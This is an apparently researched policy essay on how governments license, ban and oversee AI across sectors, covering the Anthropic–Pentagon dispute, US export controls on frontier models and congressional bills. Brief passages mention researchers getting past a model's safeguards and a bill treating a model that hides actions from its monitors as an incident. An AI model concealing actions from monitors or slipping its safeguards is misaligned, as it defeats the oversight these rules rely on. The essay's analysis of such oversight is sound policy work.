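The EU treats AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but a 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that schedules pumps to save electricity might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules at one plant but not at another, where the same error could leave a hospital without water.

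A full ban on automatic control would be dangerous because ordinary protective devices disconnect faulty power lines in a fraction of a second, far faster than any person could. It would be better to ban sole control by AI across a large area. To preserve staff skills, a state could require each utility to show once a year that its staff can run the system for three days without the AI. It could also limit the share of the region's supply that any one model controls, to reduce the risk from shared faults. Utilities could still use AI for the rest of the year.

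### Lethal force

No treaty in force specifically bans weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, though the general laws of war apply to them. The EU AI Act doesn't ban them either, because it doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, and the department can rewrite it without congressional approval.

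Congress has been considering firmer rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that aims to keep lethal force under human authority, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urges lawmakers to put strong limits in the final bill. The bill had not become law at the start of December 2026.

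Lawmakers could ban weapons that select people as targets without a person's approval. A ban on all machine decisions to fire would go too far, because warships already carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and sailors would be too slow to do it themselves. Even the narrower ban faces the serious objection that an enemy who accepts no such limit may shoot first. Machines might also eventually kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. More reliable weapons could resolve worries about mistakes, but they would worsen worries about government power, since a government with perfectly obedient weapons would no longer need soldiers' consent.

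### When a supplier sets the limit

In February 2026 an AI company, Anthropic, tried to keep its AI out of two military uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its contracts with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, had never included either use. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the department would now contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to force the removal of the safeguards against the two uses under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry.

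Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for limiting autonomous weapons and surveillance. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current AI isn't reliable enough. He accepted that they might one day prove critical to defence and offered to help make them more reliable, so a good enough record could lift that limit. He objected to surveillance because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. More accurate AI would increase that danger.

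After Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The courts have since split. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

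In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the department's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation and make it fail. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider, warning that other firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

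A supplier's limit is a poor substitute for a law. It binds only that supplier's customers, so the department can buy a model from a company with looser terms. The supplier can also change its terms when its finances or owners change, and voters have no say. Anthropic itself says that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions cover only broad areas of use.

But the department's claim that it should be free to do anything lawful is also weak while the law sets so few limits. Amodei argues that some AI surveillance is legal only because lawmakers haven't updated the law. If Congress had debated AI surveillance and allowed it, the department could fairly complain that a contractor was overruling elected lawmakers. Without such a decision by Congress, the contract was one of the few limits in place.

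### Making Congress approve each system

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe (2026) argues that an AI system that does most of a government department's work should need Congress's approval, because the Senate already has to approve the person who runs the department. In O'Keefe's view, government employees restrain a president because they have their own values, must obey the law and can go to prison if they don't. An AI system could be built to obey without hesitation, and a few such systems might do the work of a whole department.

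The procedure would run as follows:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", areas where abuse would threaten the constitutional order and remedies would come too late. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home.
2. A statute forbids the government to use AI in those areas without specific permission. Officials who wilfully break the ban, and vendors who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.
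3. The same statute approves some things in advance, including the development and testing of new systems and perhaps the use of narrow AI tools that are unlikely to displace many staff.
4. An agency builds and tests a prototype, with generous funding, and consults the relevant committees about which tests to run.
5. The president sends Congress a detailed application. It describes the system, its test results and safeguards, who may use it and for what, and which later changes should be allowed.
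6. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary law that permits that one deployment. The ban still applies to every other system.

O'Keefe gives the example of an AI system that combines data from many agencies, purchased records and public cameras to find possible crimes, then obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might catch thousands of criminals, but a president could also use it against political opponents while ignoring allies. Each person it caught might really have broken some law, and courts rarely accept a defence of selective prosecution, so the victims would have little chance of a remedy.

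This is close to a trust-scaled licence issued by a legislature. O'Keefe would let Congress begin with a small deployment and widen it as confidence grew. A breach of the safeguards could cancel the permission. Congress could also judge qualities that are hard to define in a general rule, much as senators judge a nominee's character. One such quality is whether a system behaves well when the law is unclear.

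Congress might not be able to pass these laws fast enough. The Center Square, a news service, reported in 2026 that no federal framework for AI had got out of committee in either chamber. Leading developers release new models every few months, so an agency that needed a new law for each one would often be using an old model. O'Keefe proposes that each law list the changes that need no further vote, such as security fixes. Like the FDA's change plans, this would work for patches but not for replacing the underlying model. Congress could, however, attach a batch of AI approvals to the defence authorisation bill it passes every year.

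Congress would also need people who understand the applications. It had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, according to Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026). O'Keefe wants a new Congressional AI Research Office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, a shared nonpartisan team and secure computers for classified systems. The office could run its own tests and check the agencies' tests. O'Keefe concedes that these resources alone probably wouldn't get Congress to act.

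Delay does less harm here than in most lawmaking, because the ban stays in place until Congress acts. Withdrawing an approval is the more serious problem, since Congress would have to pass another law, which a president who liked the system could veto. O'Keefe recommends liberal use of expiry dates in particularly risky cases. I would put one in every approval, because otherwise Congress could need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto and take back a power it had granted in a single vote.

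An alternative published by Lawfare follows the rules for covert action. The president would sign an "AI finding" before using a high-risk tool, notify certain congressional committees soon afterwards and keep them informed of serious failures. This would be much faster than a vote, and it might suit foreign intelligence. But the committees could only object, and by then the tool might already be in use, so for domestic prosecutions a vote seems worth the delay.

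### Why the EU bans practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans particular uses of AI instead of closing whole sectors to it. The banned uses are those that EU lawmakers consider especially harmful and contrary to fundamental rights. For example, police may not use AI to predict from profiling or personality traits alone whether someone will commit a crime. They may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, which a ban on all AI in policing would also prohibit.

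The Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, and bans schools from doing the same to pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use a similar system on its customers, although the Act treats that as high-risk. The rules probably differ because workers and pupils usually cannot freely refuse. Banning emotion recognition everywhere would have been simpler but would also have stopped some medical uses.

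Bans on practices also suit the EU's limited powers. The Act regulates the EU's single market, and national security remains the responsibility of member states, so EU lawmakers couldn't have used the Act to close the armed forces to AI.

The European Union's 2026 amendment banned two more practices, effective 2 December 2026. One ban covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, as "nudification" apps do. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* records a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, on the wider package.

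The amendment shows how carefully lawmakers have to define a practice. It bans a company from selling a system made for this purpose. It also bans a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes. A user breaks the law only by using the system for that purpose, so producing an image by accident isn't an offence. An image-generation company can stay in business by building reasonable safeguards, whereas a sectoral prohibition would have shut it down.

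The weakness of this approach is that lawmakers have to know about a harmful practice before they can ban it. The EU acted on nudification apps after they had spread widely. What a ban covers can also depend on a single word. A police force might avoid the rule on crime prediction by adding one minor fact to a profile and arguing that the prediction was no longer based "solely" on profiling. For dangers such as nuclear launch, where lawmakers can't wait for a failure and then fix the rule, closing the whole area is safer.

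### If the ban costs lives

Suppose doctors make a fatal mistake in 10 of every 100,000 cases of some kind, and an AI system would make 6. If the country has a million such cases a year, a ban on the system would result in 40 more deaths a year. In 2017 Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, modelled a similar choice for driverless cars in the United States. They compared allowing the cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In many of their scenarios, allowing them earlier saved hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades, partly because the cars improved through use.

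This objection is strong against bans based on poor performance, but much weaker for sentencing, where the question is who may take away someone's freedom, and for nuclear launch, where a small chance of error could outweigh every life saved elsewhere. It also depends on knowing the AI's error rate. Showing a difference between 10 and 6 deaths per 100,000 would take several hundred thousand cases, which nobody can collect under a total ban. As with AI therapy, the law should allow supervised trials.

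An expiry date on a ban forces lawmakers to look at new evidence, while a ban without one can survive for decades because nobody gets round to repealing it. But a ban with an expiry date might lapse merely because the legislature is deadlocked. That risk is acceptable for a ban on AI diagnosis but not for a ban on AI control of nuclear launch. For a ban on AI court judgments, I would rather have a review every few years that leaves the ban in force unless lawmakers vote to change it.

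Narrow exceptions can protect the people a ban would hurt most. A ship's crew with no doctor might be allowed to use an AI system that is banned in city hospitals, and a grid operator might be allowed to give AI full control for an hour during a storm. The law should define what counts as an emergency and require a report afterwards. Otherwise exceptions tend to grow, as ALEC's exemption for "high-need" patients easily could.

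The most useful reply is usually to ban AI from having sole control but let it advise. If doctors in the example above followed the AI's advice in three-quarters of the cases where it would have prevented a death, they would save 30 of the 40 lives and remain responsible for every decision. The other ten people would still die, which is a reason to revisit the rule once the evidence is good, because if people keep overruling correct advice, requiring human sign-off is causing the harm. Advice doesn't help when there isn't time to act on it, so ships' missile defences and the grid's protective devices need to stay outside the ban.

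### The five sectors compared

| Sector | Main grounds | Present rule | Strongest objection to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Harm that nobody can undo, with no way to build a record | US statute states a policy but sets no penalty; political statements by the US, UK, France and China; a 2023 bill to bar funding failed | Fast missiles may leave too little time for a person to decide |
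| Court judgments | Need for a human author; passing of power to AI | France bars judgments about behaviour based on automated personality assessment; EU treats court tools as high-risk from December 2027; no specific US federal ban | People wait years for decisions that AI could give in a day |
| Refusal of health insurance claims | Patients can't easily opt out or appeal; one fault can affect thousands | Binding limits on AI refusals in California, Texas and Arizona, with gaps for many employer plans; professional review in Medicare Advantage | Costs rise if insurers approve useless or fraudulent claims |
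| Power and water | Failures in many places at once; loss of the skill to take over | US rules require certified staff but don't ban AI control; EU treats safety components as high-risk from December 2027 | Some faults need a response faster than any person can give |
| Lethal force | Harm that nobody can undo; passing of power to AI | No specific treaty ban; Pentagon directive requires human judgement but not approval of each target; limits proposed in the 2027 defence bill | An enemy without such limits could react faster, and AI might come to kill fewer civilians |

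## Who should hold the power to license, and what should limit it?

No US federal law requires a licence to release an AI model. But in 2026, the Commerce Department's export controls led one company to switch off two models for everyone, and another company limited a launch at officials' request. Critics call this a licensing system without a licensing law. Several proposals in Congress would set legal limits on such power, but some would also override state rules on AI.

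### From a voluntary framework to export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump responded with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is dated 2 June, though one analysis implies it came a day earlier.

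The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with officials. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order specified that its section on frontier models did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

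Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that did require a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Anthropic needed one before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic attributed the letter to Amazon researchers finding a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities.

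On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The same day OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, having told the government who was taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

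Commerce eventually withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models might be diverted to foreign military or intelligence services. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence if the company broke its commitments or "should circumstances change".

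In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed another voluntary accord. Its steps include internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee at each company to evaluate the audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but Congress had not done so by the start of December.

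### Is this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps amount to licensing only when taken together. The administration sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may have a model. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request to delay GPT-5.6, but the request carried more weight because the administration had recently shut down a product from its competitor Anthropic.

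The administration can answer the charge that it broke its promise by pointing out that the June order did not rule out the letter to Anthropic. The order's disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and the letter relied on separate powers, mainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But a company that read the disclaimer on 2 June would hardly have expected to need a licence by 12 June.

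The security case for the controls was reasonable. A model that finds unknown vulnerabilities and writes code to exploit them could help a hostile government attack hospitals or power grids, and nobody can undo such an attack. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. Export law was also available immediately, while Congress had no bill ready.

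The legal case is weaker. Commerce had never before treated access to a model over the internet as an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it that power. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software generally wasn't an export. The part of the regulations it cited concerns particular countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter imposed the same licence requirement on every foreign person, from a Russian intelligence officer to a Canadian engineer at an American company.

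A customer of Anthropic's with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Withdrawing the controls may have left the court with little to decide. OpenAI would have had an even harder case to bring, because it had agreed to a request and had no order to challenge. The main practical difference between de facto licensing and a real licence is that a licensing law gives a refused applicant a decision, with reasons, that it can take to a judge.

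### Trusting the user as well as the model

The exemption of 26 June gave organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure access to Mythos 5 without requiring any improvement to the model, while everyone else still had to wait. GPT-5.6 likewise went to chosen partners before the public. Access widened as officials gained confidence in who was using the models, whereas California's permits and Utah's pilot widen with experience of the system itself.

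Sorting users by how much they can be trusted makes sense when the main danger is misuse. A water company can use a model to find security flaws in its own computer network, and a criminal can use the same answers to break in. Giving defenders early access lets them repair their systems first. But early access doesn't show that the model is reliable, and a trusted water company could still be harmed if the model shut down a pump by mistake. A licence therefore needs separate conditions for trust in the user and trust in the model.

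Letting officials choose users also gives them a valuable favour to hand out. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. Nobody has reported this happening, but without published criteria, outsiders couldn't tell whether a refusal was based on security or politics.

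### Five proposals for who decides

The proposals before Congress differ most in who could stop a model and what they would have to prove. The table includes OpenAI's June proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It also includes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with unusually detailed limits on emergency powers.

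| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Permanent ban on superintelligence; other advanced AI needs approval under rules still to be written | No special route reported |
| Senate draft | The federal government, with the extent of its power unsettled | Model judged unsafe | Federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
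| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Fast hearing, then two levels of federal court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after CAISI tests the model | CAISI may recommend changes but not block release | None needed |

The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would give officials the most discretion. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would pause advanced AI development until a new department had safety rules, and that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department's secretary would define "advanced" and could change the definition over time.

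The ban is also broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include a system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would argue that models already on sale meet this definition. A prohibition that carries prison terms should make clear to developers whether their existing products are illegal.

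Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain unsafe models. In mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

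Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict a model or shut it down. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and keep the order proportionate. A covered incident could be an unintended action that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. It could also be a model hiding an action from its monitors, even if nobody was hurt.

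The bill lets the secretary use this power only after an incident has happened outside a test. If testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the secretary could not act on that finding under this power until something went wrong. The FRONTIER Act would allow earlier action. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it covers foreseeable risks of a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, if the model contributes materially in certain ways, such as giving help with a cyber weapon that isn't otherwise publicly available.

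OpenAI's blueprint would leave the final decision on releasing a model to developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), by an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the blueprint clause by clause. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release, but a developer could ignore its advice as long as it published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that this rule is weakest when the testers are busiest. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a proposal that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

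### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Senate talks had stalled before the election. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the short session after the election. Republicans will lose their committee chairs in January, so Cruz will no longer control the Commerce Committee's schedule. Klobuchar's demand that developers work with government experts on testing may then have more influence.

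The two House bills on emergency orders have Democratic sponsors who will be in the majority. The Ban Superintelligence Act also has better prospects than it had in September, but Wilkins reports that support from moderate Democrats remains uncertain. Trump could veto any of these bills. OpenAI's blueprint is a company proposal, so it has effect only if lawmakers adopt parts of it.

### When companies write their own test

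Large AI companies have most of the expertise needed to test their models, so a regulator can't simply keep them out. Khan warns that CAISI would develop its methods in collaboration with these companies and rely partly on their measurements. A neutral law could then rest on tests that suit the companies already in the market. If a developer persuades the regulator to measure only the hazards that the developer's safeguards handle well, the developer will pass, but a competitor with different safeguards may not.

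The regulator could publish its methods and invite outside researchers to check them, but still decide what they contain. It will also need to hire people from AI companies, which makes conflicts of interest likely. Khan recommends rules on when such staff must recuse themselves, and waiting periods before they can move between the regulator and the industry. Otherwise, a tester who hopes to work for a developer might judge it leniently.

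Private auditors have a similar problem because the developer pays them. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent verification organisations, which the largest developers would have to hire. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether these organisations were independent of the industry. Khan suggests that the government could test models itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. That seems better for the most dangerous models, provided Congress pays for enough staff. Private auditors would be more useful for AI systems in hospitals, because there are far more of them.

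Employees can reveal problems that an audit misses. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique, points out that the FRONTIER Act would let anyone send a confidential incident report but omits the protection against retaliation that was in an earlier House draft. Without that protection, an engineer who reports a hidden fault could lose their job. Restoring it would impose very little burden.

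### What a licence costs a small company

A fixed licensing cost hurts small companies more than large ones. If an application required $5 million of testing and legal work, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion and 10% for one with revenue of $50 million. Large companies may therefore welcome a licence that is expensive for everyone. Khan describes audits and tests as a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it tries to enter the frontier.

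The usual safeguard is a threshold. The FRONTIER Act would apply basic reporting duties to any developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Annual audits would start only at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Continuous outside verification would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. These thresholds would spare almost every start-up.

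A small company can make a dangerous model. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, so a well-funded newcomer with a powerful model and few customers would not be covered. It would be safer to base the safety test on the model's abilities or the danger of its use, and the government could test models free of charge for companies that can't afford it. For services, a small first step also keeps the initial cost down.

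### Favours, punishments and speech

Political favouritism is the most serious objection to giving one official this power. That official could hold up one company's model for a month while approving a competitor's. The Trump administration was already in court with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use when the Commerce Department stopped its models. Amazon's researchers had reported a real weakness, so the June letter may not have been retaliation, but the public had no good way to check.

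Published criteria would make unequal treatment easier to spot. The official would also have to give written reasons connecting the evidence to the criteria. If Commerce had let one company release a model with a known bypass and stopped another for the same fault, comparing the two sets of reasons would reveal the inconsistency. Some evidence would have to stay secret, because details of how to bypass a safeguard would help attackers. A judge could read that part privately while the public got a summary.

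Officials could also use a licence to influence what a model tells people. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly make demands about content as a condition of release, and points to Trump's earlier order against "woke AI". Suppose an official suggests in a phone call that a chatbot should describe the president's record more favourably. To avoid a delay, the company might agree without telling its users.

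American courts already limit such pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. How far the Constitution protects a model's answers is less settled, and a company that needs approval for its next model may be reluctant to sue. A licensing law could limit conditions to named hazards, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and ban conditions about political views. It could also require officials to publish every request to delay or restrict a release, including informal ones. Customers should also be able to sue, as Anthropic's customer did in June.

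### Deadlines and orders that expire

A deadline stops an authority from refusing an application by never answering it, but the law also has to say what happens if the authority misses the deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead, which protects companies from delay but could put an untested model on the market. Under the Kill Switch Act, if the secretary doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the petition fails and the shutdown continues. For new releases, Khan instead proposes a short extension, which is sensible if the law allows only one and makes the regulator explain why it needs more time. Otherwise an understaffed office could keep extending the deadline.

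Emergency orders need an expiry date because officials rarely have a reason to give up a power. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, unless the secretary made a new one. Each order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for ending it. At the hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, so the company wouldn't have to prove its model was safe. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders, and a company's petition would not pause one.

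If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June, a provisional order of 12 June against Anthropic would have ended by 27 July unless there had been a written finding. A provisional order and a final one could together last 135 days, which might cover much of a model's commercial life. A restriction that long is acceptable if the danger is real, but it is a good reason for the courts to hear these cases quickly.

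The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It probably wouldn't prevent a repeat of the June letter, because Commerce based that letter on a different ground, diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could cite diversion again and avoid the Act's hearing, expiry date and burden of proof. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review whichever legal power an administration uses, and Congress could add that requirement to the bill in one sentence.

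No single office needs to hold all of this power. A public testing body could report what a model does, a named official could decide whether to restrict it, and a court could review the decision. Regulators who know a particular service are better placed to grant licences for it, as the DMV does for vehicles. They should be separate from offices that promote the industry, since a lack of separation contributed to Utah's dispute with its medical board.

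### How Congress could remove state rules

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. Congress can also pre-empt all state rules on a subject. An executive order normally can't override state law unless Congress has given the president that power. Most of the licences and bans described so far are state rules, so the wording of a federal pre-emption clause could decide whether they remain in force.

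The narrower proposals would leave most state laws on AI use in place. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would not apply to laws on their use or deployment. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. It names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, but states could still regulate the companies and people who use AI.

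Illinois's ban on AI therapy would probably survive under both, because it regulates a service. So would a state licence for an AI system in a hospital. But if the licence required the developer of the underlying model to hand over training records or announce each update, a court might treat that as regulating development. A state could reduce this risk by instead requiring the hospital to choose a supplier that promised to provide the information.

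The Senate draft is a bigger threat because, according to Stan, it would override state AI laws, though no published text shows which ones. A broad clause could remove Utah's AI law, which lets officials suspend the ordinary rules on prescribing for Doctronic. If those ordinary rules stayed in place, the company could lose its permission and its AI could no longer renew prescriptions. In Illinois, by contrast, removing the ban on AI therapy might let companies offer it unless older licensing laws stopped them.

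Separately, federal law has barred states since 1976 from setting requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. Courts have applied this most strongly to devices that went through the FDA's full approval process. If an AI clinician went through that process, its maker could argue that a state examination was an extra requirement. The state would reply that it was regulating the practice of medicine, as states traditionally have. Bressman and colleagues' plan for combining FDA review with clinical licences could depend on how courts ruled.

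Companies have a fair case for one national rule on model releases. A developer can't easily put a different model in each state, and 50 sets of tests would take up experts' time without making anyone much safer. The case is weaker for services, because a state can limit an AI prescriber to its own pharmacies and learn from the results. If Utah's rules prove too loose or Illinois's too strict, other states can choose differently.

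Khan warns that Congress could cancel working state laws years before federal testers have methods to replace them. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, but agencies often miss such deadlines. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping each state rule in force until the federal rule replacing it takes effect.

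## What makes these rules hard to administer and enforce?

The EU adopted its rules for high-risk AI in 2024 but has postponed most of them to December 2027 or later, because the standards, authorities and assessors they depend on weren't ready. Any licensing authority could face the same shortage. It would also have to decide which company holds a licence, make sure human reviewers actually check the system's output, find companies that never applied, and be able to revoke the licence of a hospital that has come to rely on the system.

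### Which company should hold the licence?

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses an AI system to decide how urgently each emergency patient needs a doctor. A start-up built the system on a general model from an American company. The system puts a man having a heart attack at the back of the queue. The cause could be the model, the start-up's instructions to it, or a mistake the hospital made when connecting the system to patient records, so the American company, the start-up and the hospital can each blame the others.

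Under the EU AI Act, the start-up is the provider and has most of the duties. These include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). The hospital, as the deployer, has lighter duties, such as following the start-up's instructions. But a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on another company's system, modifies it substantially or turns it to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). This is fair because whoever chooses a new use should be responsible for it. However, a hospital could accidentally become responsible for the provider's duties if its staff began sorting patients with a chatbot it had bought for writing letters.

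Several authorities share supervision. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the systems built on them. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the AI Office also supervises a system if the same corporate group made both the system and its model, with some exceptions. In the Lyon case, the AI Office could question the American company, while French authorities dealt with the start-up and the hospital. Neither side would see the whole chain unless they shared what they found.

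The start-up is in the most awkward position because it has to vouch for a model it can't inspect. The Act requires the start-up's suppliers to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access it needs, but a start-up has little bargaining power against a company thousands of times its size. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices by letting suppliers give it confidential technical information in a "master file", which device makers can refer to in their applications without seeing it. An AI licensing authority could accept similar files from model companies.

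Aviation regulators separately certify the aircraft design, the engine and the airline that carries passengers. Requiring three full licences for every AI service would be slow and expensive. It would probably be better to license only the company that sells the finished service, since it chooses the model and sets the limits. The licence would require that company to have insurance and a contract obliging the model's developer to announce changes in advance. A hospital using the service would need only a local approval, and patients could claim compensation from the licence holder in every case.

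### Can regulators find the staff and assessors?

The EU's experience shows how much has to be in place before a compulsory check can begin.

| What the EU needed | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, later August 2025 | Standards bodies missed both dates and published one standard in October 2026 |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | By 17 June 2026, 9 of the 27 member states had named both kinds of authority they need |
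| Rules for stand-alone high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The law presumes that a company following the standards meets the corresponding requirements. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what the Act means by, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them. The two bodies have published one, on quality management (how a company organises its work), and are still developing the rest.

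*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the two national roles. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale and can fine companies. A notifying authority appoints the outside assessors who examine some systems before sale. Less than seven weeks before the rules were originally due to start, six countries had named neither authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments. Another 12 had appointed one authority or were still working on the appointments.

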